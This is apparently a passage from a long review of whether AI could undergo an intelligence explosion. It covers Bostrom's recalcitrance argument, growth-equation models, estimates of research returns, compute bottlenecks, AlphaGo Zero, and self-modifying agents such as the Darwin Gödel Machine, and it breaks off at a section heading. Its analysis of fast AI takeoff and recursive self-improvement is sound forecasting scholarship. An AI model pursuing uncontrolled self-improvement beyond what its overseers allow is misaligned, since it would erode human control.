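With those definitions the equation can't be wrong, any more than speed can fail to equal distance divided by time. The real claims are about how the two quantities change. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise with intelligence once a system does much of the work of improving itself. If it rises in proportion, everything depends on recalcitrance:

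- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If it falls as intelligence rises, in inverse proportion, growth is hyperbolic, which means that intelligence reaches infinity on a fixed date.
- If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear.

Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) works out the case where recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence and concludes that there would be no explosion. He says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, which seems too strong, because Thorstad reports that Bostrom expected improvements to brain emulations to hit diminishing returns, perhaps soon. Recalcitrance could also rise much more slowly than Benthall assumes. If it rises only with the square root of intelligence,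 intelligence grows with the square of time, so each year adds more than the last even though each doubling takes longer.

Bostrom gives reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. For example, engineers could simplify the simulated neurons in a working brain emulation to make it run faster, or give an AI much more text to learn from. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason why they should continue through several orders of magnitude. He thinks some of Bostrom's other reasons only restate the hypothesis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives the example that AI could be one software insight away from an intelligence explosion.

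Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the same problem as one of investment. A mind can use its thinking to get a larger brain, a faster brain or a better design, and any of these lets it do more thinking. Yudkowsky calls the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. An explosion needs returns high enough that each round of investment makes a bigger one possible. He didn't claim to know how the returns change as investment grows. He proposed that each side in the debate write down its assumed return curves and state which curves it thinks past observations have ruled out, so that the disagreement would at least be about data rather than intuitions.

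### Attempts to find a limit in principle

Benthall looks for a limit on self-improvement that would hold whatever the evidence turned out to be. He focuses on prediction, which he considers part of intelligence, and models a predictor that uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of data. The predictor can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from better prior probabilities, or by getting better data. He argues that on fixed hardware, its accuracy is limited to perfect calculation and its speed to what the hardware allows. It also can't improve its prior intelligently, because the prior is by definition whatever it didn't learn from data. The remaining option is better data, which it has to get from the outside world. He concludes that self-improvement through algorithms alone is too difficult to produce an intelligence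 explosion.

Benthall identifies the limits but doesn't measure how far away they are. A perfect calculation is out of reach for most real problems. With 300 yes-or-no unknowns and no shortcuts, it would involve about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real systems therefore have to approximate, and a better algorithm may approximate far better than a worse one on the same machine. Benthall says that his argument isn't decisive.

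*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) contains a theorem that seems to rule out Good's series of machines. Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. A short computer program can represent an ordinal, and larger ordinals require increasingly inventive programs. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all those for which it knows a program.

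He proves that if one agent knows another's code, and knows that the other believes only truths, then the first agent is the more intelligent. In the proof, the first agent uses the code to list every ordinal the second one knows, then uses the list to construct a program for an ordinal larger than all of them. A machine that designs a successor would normally know the successor's code and would want the successor to be truthful, so it seems that the successor must be less intelligent than its designer.

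The theorem doesn't apply to the developers of a large neural network, though, because they have its complete code but no guarantee that it is truthful, even if they want it to be. Alexander's agents also have unlimited time to think, so his measure ignores differences in speed, which would matter a great deal in a takeoff. With unlimited time and paper, for example, a person could carry out every step of a chess program by hand and play exactly the same moves, but the program would win a timed game.

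Alexander points out a further exception. Two machines could each write part of a successor and keep that part secret from the other, so neither would know the whole code. Since designers could avoid the limit this way, it probably doesn't restrict how intelligent machines can become. Alexander claims only that an explosion isn't inevitable.

Hutter asks who could observe an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world on ever faster computers. If the minds and their virtual world speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside can record events and play them back in slow motion for a while, but they fall further and further behind. Since perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, he thinks a very advanced society might eventually look like noise too.

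Hutter's argument depends on the virtual world being closed off. An AI that designs drugs or factories acts on a world that hasn't sped up, and people could count the drugs and factories without following its reasoning. He also accepts that outsiders might see intelligence increase up to a certain point, which covers at least the early part of a takeoff.

Hutter is less certain whether intelligence has an upper limit. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a player could learn a perfect strategy, and more intelligence would then make no difference. The general measure he favours averages an agent's performance over all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, and it also has a maximum score. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because people might be far below the maximum. He doubts that they are near it but can't exclude the possibility.

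Hutter also writes that an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power seems implausible, even with better algorithms. He gives no derivation for this claim, and much of the recent mathematical work is about the case where computing power is fixed.

### The growth equation

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Ord explains how forecasters adapted it to AI by letting it describe software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. The derivation takes five steps:

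1. Call software efficiency A and research effort R. The growth rate of A is k·R^λ·A^(−β), where k is a constant.
2. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is less than 1, it less than doubles, because researchers duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve.
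3. While people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies add researchers. For A to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of R. When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort doubles as often as effort does, so λ/β is the returns to research, r.
4. Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The amount of AI labour is proportional to A, so R is too.
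5. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

(Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β instead, which also passes 1 when λ passes β.)

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before: 6 months, 5.2, 4.5 and so on. The infinite series adds up to 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

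| Increase in efficiency | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 43 months | 120 months | 605 months |
| Infinite | 46 months | never | never |

Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, so 1.2 is an odd value. But the timing depends only on λ − β, so λ = 0.8 with β = 0.6 gives the same figures as the first column, even though r is then 1.33 instead of 1.2. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it does.

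In the equation, β already represents Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. He knows his opponents' models allow for this, and he replies that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. That is true, but the AI workforce compounds over the same rounds. The decline outweighs that growth only if β is larger than λ, and a β above zero may still be smaller than λ.

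Even in the last column, where there is no explosion and progress slows from the first doubling, efficiency rises 32-fold in a little over three years. This gives some support to *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical sceptics that Tom Davidson co-wrote. It separates weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and, for AI safety, nearly as worrying. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that rapid, safety-relevant self-improvement is credible.

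Hardly anyone takes the infinite efficiency at 46 months literally. Thorstad mentions a well-known 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A hyperbolic curve can fit well for a long time before something the model leaves out changes the trend.

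Ord points out that the continuous equation leaves out the fact that improvements arrive in rounds, each of which takes time. If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so efficiency can't become infinite. In the example, doublings take less than a month from the fourteenth onward, about 39 months in. If the shortest possible round lasts a month, the equation stops being a good guide at about that point. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each round might bring more doublings than the last.

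If each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before, as in a speed explosion, efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time even if every round adds only one unit. The most extreme forecasts therefore depend mainly on how short the rounds can get. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that their length could get arbitrarily close to zero.

### When computing power is scarce

The fourth step of the derivation assumes that research needs only researchers. But AI researchers also have to run experiments, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can run. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) treats this limit as one of two major obstacles to such an explosion, along with the months it can take to train each new system.

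How much limited computing power would slow research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. If research labour and computing power substitute poorly for each other, adding more of one eventually helps little without more of the other. A simple formula is R = LC/(L + C), where R is research output, L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. Suppose C stays at 100 while L starts at 1 and grows in step with efficiency. At first, labour is scarce and R is about 0.99. R rises to 50 when L reaches 100, and to about 99 when L reaches 10,000, but it stays below 100 however large L becomes.

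With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the values that gave infinite efficiency within 46 months, the growth rate now rises to a peak and then falls. It peaks at about one and a half times its starting value, when efficiency has risen 20-fold. It is roughly back to its starting value when efficiency has risen 125-fold, and less than a quarter of that value at a thousandfold. Growth slows because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort almost stops rising. A larger λ would delay the peak but not remove it.

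Thorstad borrows a similar argument about algorithms from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process gets only ten times faster.

Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, and they think this could allow progress to keep accelerating. In the formula, C would then rise along with L. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments every time efficiency doubles, the original threshold of r above 1 applies again. If the number of experiments rises only with the square root of efficiency, experiments eventually limit progress, and long-run acceleration requires r to be above 2.

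A forecaster who knew λ, β, the shortest possible round and how well labour replaces experiments could use these models to calculate whether progress accelerates and roughly how fast. Small errors in those inputs make a large difference. In the example without a computing bottleneck, lowering λ from 1.2 to 1.05 moves the date of infinite efficiency from 46 months to about 176, and at 0.95 there is no such date. Algebra cannot show which value is right, so Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, has grown. They conclude that r is probably above 1.

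## Evidence from narrow AI systems

Eth and Davidson had no general system from which to estimate r, so they relied on narrow ones, mainly programs that recognize images. Other forecasters have used evidence from programs that learned Go by playing against themselves and, more recently, from programs that rewrite their own code. Researchers can measure how quickly these systems improve, but it is much harder to infer from those measurements how quickly a general system that does AI research would improve.

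### Progress per unit of research effort

Measuring software progress requires separating it from hardware progress. OpenAI does this by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much less computing power a newer algorithm needs to reach it. In an early survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) compared gains from better algorithms with gains from better hardware. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, lists the domains: chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming, some forms of machine learning, and SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed fairly smooth curves over the years.

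The smooth curves are mild evidence against forecasts in which a single insight suddenly multiplies AI's ability, although the research behind the curves was done by people. The comparison with hardware doesn't give a value of r, because that requires a measure of research effort. The choice of domains may also overstate how much algorithms contribute. AI Impacts, a research project that summarizes Grace's findings, notes that mixed integer programming drew attention because its performance had improved so much.

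AI Impacts also reports that machine learning had seen steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy. Deep learning was just taking off at the time, so it would have been badly wrong to infer that the field was running out of ideas. Percentage accuracy, like the MMLU scores that El Louadi cites, flattens near its maximum however good the research is.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared software progress with research effort in five fields.

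| Software | Period | Efficiency growth | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish engine) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | Publishing authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | Publishing authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
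| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | Publishing authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | Publishing authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The chess range is two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the others are 90% intervals. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish is open source, and its developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent speed-ups, counting about 99 points as one doubling of speed. They measured effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day to check proposed changes.

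Dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing gives the simplest estimate of r, 2.4. Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 from the same data by fitting the growth equation and allowing for random jumps. Simple division works when both quantities grow steadily, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. The choice of method alone can therefore move the estimate of r from well above the threshold to just below it.

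An r of 0.83 would still allow a lot of progress. Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. If AI systems took over the research and effort grew in step with efficiency, each doubling would take only about 6% longer than the one before. Ten doublings would take about 13 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times if r were 1.

The evidence from the other four fields is much thinner. Erdil and colleagues had only one growth rate for each field, so they started with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it once. To calculate their intervals, they assumed that the growth equation is correct and that the number of authors is the right measure of effort. They had too little data to check these assumptions.

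### How the measure of effort changes r

SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a much higher r, because research effort on them also grew much more slowly. For computer vision, simple division gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. If the effort that mattered came from a smaller group working on the best systems, r would be about 0.7 if that group doubled every 6 months, 1 if it doubled every 9 months, and about 2.7 if it doubled every two years. Erdil and colleagues warn that such differences are large when a field is new, because a narrow count of researchers starts from a low base and can grow far faster than a broad one.

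Eth and Davidson offer a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. They use Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) for a median improvement of 28% a year on very large problems. Computer programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States had grown by about 7% a year, so they get an r of about 4. But most programmers don't invent algorithms, and Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about this figure. Close to half of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's data had barely improved, which would put their r near zero.

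The two groups also disagree about which field to trust most. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the institute where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked, puts the most weight on chess because it has better data. It concludes that chess is weak evidence against an explosion and that the results overall aren't strong evidence for one. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision more relevant because it uses deep learning, as language models do. They say the chess algorithms don't depend on deep learning, though Stockfish did gain its small neural network in 2020. Computer vision is more relevant but poorly measured, so neither field is clearly the better guide.

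The computer vision figure also measures how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the argument about a growing AI workforce concerns how efficiently one can be run. This difference may not matter much, since Eth and Davidson report that OpenAI found training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months, over slightly different periods.

Eth and Davidson then adjust r upward. They think it could as much as double because improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training algorithms. New capabilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is an r of roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. The measurements alone give a lower range, so much of the case for an r well above 1 depends on these adjustments.

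Even without them, the range for computer vision is consistent with very different takeoffs. Suppose AI systems do all the research without getting in each other's way, r stays constant, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would then take about 22 months at the bottom of the range and about 3 months at the top.

### What happens if the hardware stops growing

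All these estimates come from periods when computing power was also growing. Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may have let researchers explore more complex algorithms, in which case software progress would slow if hardware stopped improving. Stockfish is a particularly clear example because effort is measured by the number of tests, which take computing power to run. Its r is therefore closer to a return on experiments than a return on researchers' thinking. If AI systems could do unlimited thinking but had a fixed number of chips, the number of tests might not grow as it did for Stockfish.

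*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power. Labour replaces it fairly easily in the baseline model, but not in a second model, which concerns experiments at the frontier.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting this makes an intelligence explosion more likely. But it also argues that much of the measured progress may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. That would make an explosion less likely, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't expect the same gains.

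The answer is no clearer for language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning that fall on both sides of 1, and it describes the available measures of effort and progress as very imperfect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses 1.25, a value from Erdil and colleagues' work, as its default, and allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in the parameter it derives from that value.

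### Estimates from 2026

Software has kept improving quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The training time halved about every nine months, close to the eight-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson cite for language models from 2012 to 2023.

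Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that, for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates a larger gap in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he says the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

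In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Like Thorstad's point, this makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A software r below 1 wouldn't rule out an explosion involving the rest of the economy either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models two more kinds of feedback: research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Together these can offset diminishing returns within software. But such an explosion would probably be slower than one driven by software alone, since it would depend on building things like chip factories.

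### AlphaGo Zero

Estimates of r describe how software improves when people do research on it, while self-play shows how far a program can improve without anyone changing its design.

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, after learning partly from records of human games. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* noted that the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than any previously reported Go program, which made it hard to tell how much of the advance came from better algorithms.

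DeepMind described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The program played on only four of Google's specialized chips, although generating its training games took many more. DeepMind gave it the rules of Go but no human games, so it began by playing at random. It improved by repeating the following steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
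2. A search program uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue, with 1,600 simulations per move. The move it chooses is usually better than the network's first suggestion.
3. When the game ends, the network trains to predict both the moves the search chose and the winner.
4. The better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0. It had played 4.9 million games by then, or about 19 every second. A person who played ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play that many. So AlphaGo Zero learned very quickly in calendar time, but it used far more experience than any human player gets.

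DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. After about 3 days, it passed the version that had beaten Lee, which was rated at 3,739 Elo points. After about 21 days, it reached the level of AlphaGo Master, a stronger version rated at 4,858, and it finished at 5,185. It therefore gained about 62 points a day between day 3 and day 21, but only about 17 a day after that.

Growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent also slowed, from about 43% a day to about 10%, so Elo's logarithmic scale doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

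Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero's success favoured his side of his long-running argument with Hanson, who had expected progress to depend heavily on accumulated knowledge and many specialized components. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go, used a simpler design than its predecessors, and became stronger than they were. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but he thought even narrow systems shouldn't improve this quickly if AI progress had to be slow and domain-specific.

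In *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017), Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, widely useful tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms for ordering lists and linear regression for making predictions from large tables of numbers. None had come close to producing general intelligence, and Hanson doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed to achieve it.

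Yudkowsky had the better case on human knowledge, since AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could learn Go without it, though people had studied the game for centuries. But Hanson's reply on takeoff is hard to answer with evidence from Go. One simple program learning one game very well doesn't show how many such programs a general system would need, or whether a single program could do the work of all of them.

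### Learning without fixed rules

We can't tell from the flattening in Go whether a general system's progress would flatten too. AlphaGo Zero's gains may have shrunk because it was approaching perfect play, which nobody can exceed, or because its network was too small or its training method could no longer improve it much. Size was probably part of the explanation, since the larger network ended up much stronger than the smaller one, though it also trained for longer. A general system could get a larger network or a better training method, and the limit on its work in chemistry or AI research could be much further away.

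The fast early progress may not carry over either. The rules of Go let a computer generate millions of games and determine who won each one, but medical researchers have no such rules to work from. If a treatment takes two years to show its effects, an AI system can't run 4.9 million trials in three days, and a simulation would help only if its designers already knew enough about the body to make it accurate.

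AI research falls somewhere between Go and medicine in how easily results can be tested. A program can quickly check whether a piece of code runs faster, but finding out whether a new training method improves a large model may take weeks. It is harder still to measure whether the method has made the model better at open-ended work. A system could therefore improve very quickly on the parts of AI research with good tests and slowly on the rest.

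Yudkowsky anticipated part of this reply. He suggested that Hanson's side might now have to assume that many facts about the world are very hard to learn, even for an AI that thinks extremely fast. He wanted people to look for evidence against that assumption. Go couldn't provide much of that evidence, because everything a player needs to know follows from the rules.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

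AlphaGo Zero's loop improved its network but not its learning method. Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) comes closer to what Good had in mind, because it edits its own code, including the code that does the editing. Its name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's older proposal for a Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for almost any real program, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes and tests them instead.

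The system begins with a coding agent, a language model connected to tools for reading and editing files. The agent proposes a change to its own code, and the resulting new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps agents that work in an archive, including some that aren't the best so far, and chooses from the archive when it creates the next one, so an unpromising agent can be the ancestor of a very good one.

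The agents could change their tools, their instructions to the language model and how they organized their work, but not the language model itself, the tasks, or the rules for keeping and choosing agents. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the same agent always made the changes, so improvements didn't feed back into the ability to improve. This version still found better agents, but its gains were smaller. This is useful evidence that the feedback loop contributed to the gains in the full system, although ordinary trial and error would have produced some of them.

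Eighty rounds are too few to show where the gains would have ended. The gains lasted longer than in the experiments that El Louadi described, where they levelled off after one or two cycles. But there is a limit to how much an agent can improve by giving a fixed language model better tools, and a score of 50% can rise by at most another 50 points. The rise from 20% to 50% also can't be converted into a value of r, because a benchmark percentage doesn't measure how much more research the new agent can do.

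Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better algorithms rather than better versions of itself. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic test that scores the result. Language models then propose edits, and the system saves promising programs and builds on them. The language models and the test stay fixed during a search.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method known before that, which dates from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. A score that only matches the best known result doesn't show whether the search reached the true limit or stopped short of it.

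AlphaEvolve also made part of the training software for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. Gemini models proposed the edits, so this was a small but complete feedback loop. If each generation of models cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said each pass through the loop took months.

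*Hyperagents* (Zhang et al., 2026) removes a restriction of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The earlier system relied on coding tasks, where an agent that gets better at the task also gets better at editing its own code. That doesn't hold for other tasks, such as reviewing papers. The new system combines the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes in one program, and it can edit both. It developed features such as a lasting memory and a record of its own performance, and some of these improvements still helped when the researchers gave it a different kind of task. It still depended on a language model it couldn't retrain and on tests chosen by people.

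### The transfer problem

A measurement from a narrow system can support a takeoff forecast only if the narrow system resembles the general one in the ways that produced the result. At least five things have to carry over:

1. The improved system does the research that leads to the next improvement.
2. Progress depends on the same scarce inputs, such as researchers, chips or data.
3. Tests of whether a change is an improvement are about equally fast, cheap and reliable.
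4. There is a similar amount of room left for improvement.
5. Getting better at the measured task also means getting better at the other tasks that matter to the forecast.

People disagree about whether intelligence consists mostly of a few general abilities or of many separate skills. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), Hanson describes this as one of his main disagreements with Yudkowsky. If the first view is right, a system that becomes superhuman at mathematics and coding should quickly learn almost everything else, but if the second is right, developers will have to work on each skill. Hanson leans toward the second view and notes that AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding, where computers can easily check the answers.

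Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop could accelerate the narrow capabilities while the broad ones improve much more slowly. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that fully automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. If they are right, AI research ability could explode without a full takeoff.

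Here are the five conditions for one result from each kind of evidence.

| Condition | Stockfish's r of 0.83 | AlphaGo Zero's 40-day curve | The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The improved system does the next round of research | No. A better chess engine is no better at programming. | Partly. It produces better training games but can't change its learning method. | Partly. It edits its own code but can't retrain its language model. |
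| Same scarce inputs | Doubtful. The measured input is tests, which need growing computing power. | No. Computers can generate unlimited games. | Partly. It needs computing power for coding tests but runs no large training experiments. |
| Similar tests | No. Games give a clear result quickly. | No. The rules decide every game. | Only for coding tasks with automatic tests. |
| Similar room for improvement | Unknown. Perfect play sets a limit. | Unknown. The fixed language model limits the agent. |
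| Gains spread to other tasks | No. It only plays chess. | No. It only plays Go. | Partly. Its improvements also helped with other programming languages and language models. |

The Stockfish estimate is still useful for forecasting whether progress accelerates, because it shows that one kind of software had returns near the threshold over 11 years. AlphaGo Zero is more relevant to how fast a system can improve when computers can generate all the experience it needs. It provides very little evidence about r, because nobody increased the research effort and measured the effect.

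The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to meeting the first condition, but the language model that produces most of its reasoning did not change. To measure a fuller self-improvement loop, researchers would have to let the agent help train its next language model, then check whether the new model made the next improvement easier or harder to find.

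## Evidence from evolution and human learning

For most of this debate's history, people were the only general intelligence anyone could study. A person can learn chess, Portuguese and organic chemistry with the same brain, so people easily meet the definition of minimal adaptivity. But takeoff is about machines, so evidence from people is a substitute, and a forecaster has to work out which facts about people also apply to machines.

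Humans show, at a minimum, that general intelligence is possible, and Chalmers used them as evidence of this. They also show that general intelligence doesn't automatically bring fast progress. Our species is at least 200,000 years old and spent most of that time making stone tools. Forecasters disagree about what eventually sped up progress, and about whether something similar could happen with AI.

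### From chimpanzees to humans

A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimetres. *Australopithecus*, an early human relative that lived about three million years ago, had a brain of about 450. The later *Homo erectus* averaged around 900, and modern humans average about 1,350. Individuals vary a lot around these figures. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, repeats Yudkowsky's figure of a fourfold difference between chimpanzees and humans, slightly more than these averages give.

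Yudkowsky draws two conclusions from the record. The first is that large gains in ability don't always need exponentially more hardware, since hominids became vastly more capable while their brains grew only a few times larger. The second is that the brain's organisation had to improve as well as its size. Selection can change a simple trait like brain size quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, the change would have taken much less time. From *Australopithecus* to modern humans, the brain tripled over roughly 120,000 generations, an average increase of less than a thousandth of one percent per generation.

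In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky also argues that extra brain tissue became more valuable over time, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a large head makes birth dangerous, so selection should enlarge the brain only until the drawbacks of a little more tissue match its benefits. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, and he infers from this that the benefits were rising. This assumes that the drawbacks didn't shrink. Better food could have made a large brain easier to sustain without making it more useful. The benefits were also in surviving descendants, whose number may not track the ability to do research.

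In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky applied this history to AI. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. Natural selection produced this generality by adding relatively few genes. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. If AI is similar, developers could make a system far more general with a modest change, and the system might have had little economic effect before that change.

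Evidence from evolution and human learning doesn't establish how fast an AGI takeoff would be. *Superintelligence* suggests that AI could pass through the human range of intelligence quickly because that range is narrow. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that knowing the range is narrow isn't enough to work out how long AI development will take to cross it.

### What evolution was selecting for

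Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. His reply relies on a broader claim that evolution and engineering both smoothly improve the abilities they select for, while other abilities can change abruptly. Selection favoured chimpanzees and early humans that left more descendants in their own surroundings. It couldn't favour a gene because it would help someone build a reactor 100,000 years later. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is much smaller at finding food in a forest than at engineering.

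On this reading, the jump in technology is weak evidence of how hard general intelligence is to build. Companies will train AI to do useful work, so a system partway to human level should already do much of it.

Yudkowsky agrees that, since evolution wasn't directed at generality, the path should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it. His examples were GPT-3, a language model, and MuZero, a game-playing program, which he thought were unusually broad for how shallow they were. But he still thinks evolution showed that small design changes can bring very large gains in generality, and that AI developers could come across such a change.

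A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thinks that simple changes probably did make our ancestors much better at accumulating culture. The narrower disagreement is about whether AI developers would overlook changes like that. If they adopt every simple, powerful improvement as soon as it becomes available, there won't be a large gain left to find. AlphaGo Zero's simpler design is a small piece of evidence for both sides, because DeepMind missed it when building the original AlphaGo but found it less than two years later.

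The argument from evolution probably shouldn't change anyone's takeoff forecast very much. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's reply, but its author reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff and calls the arguments on this subject quite speculative.

### Accumulated culture

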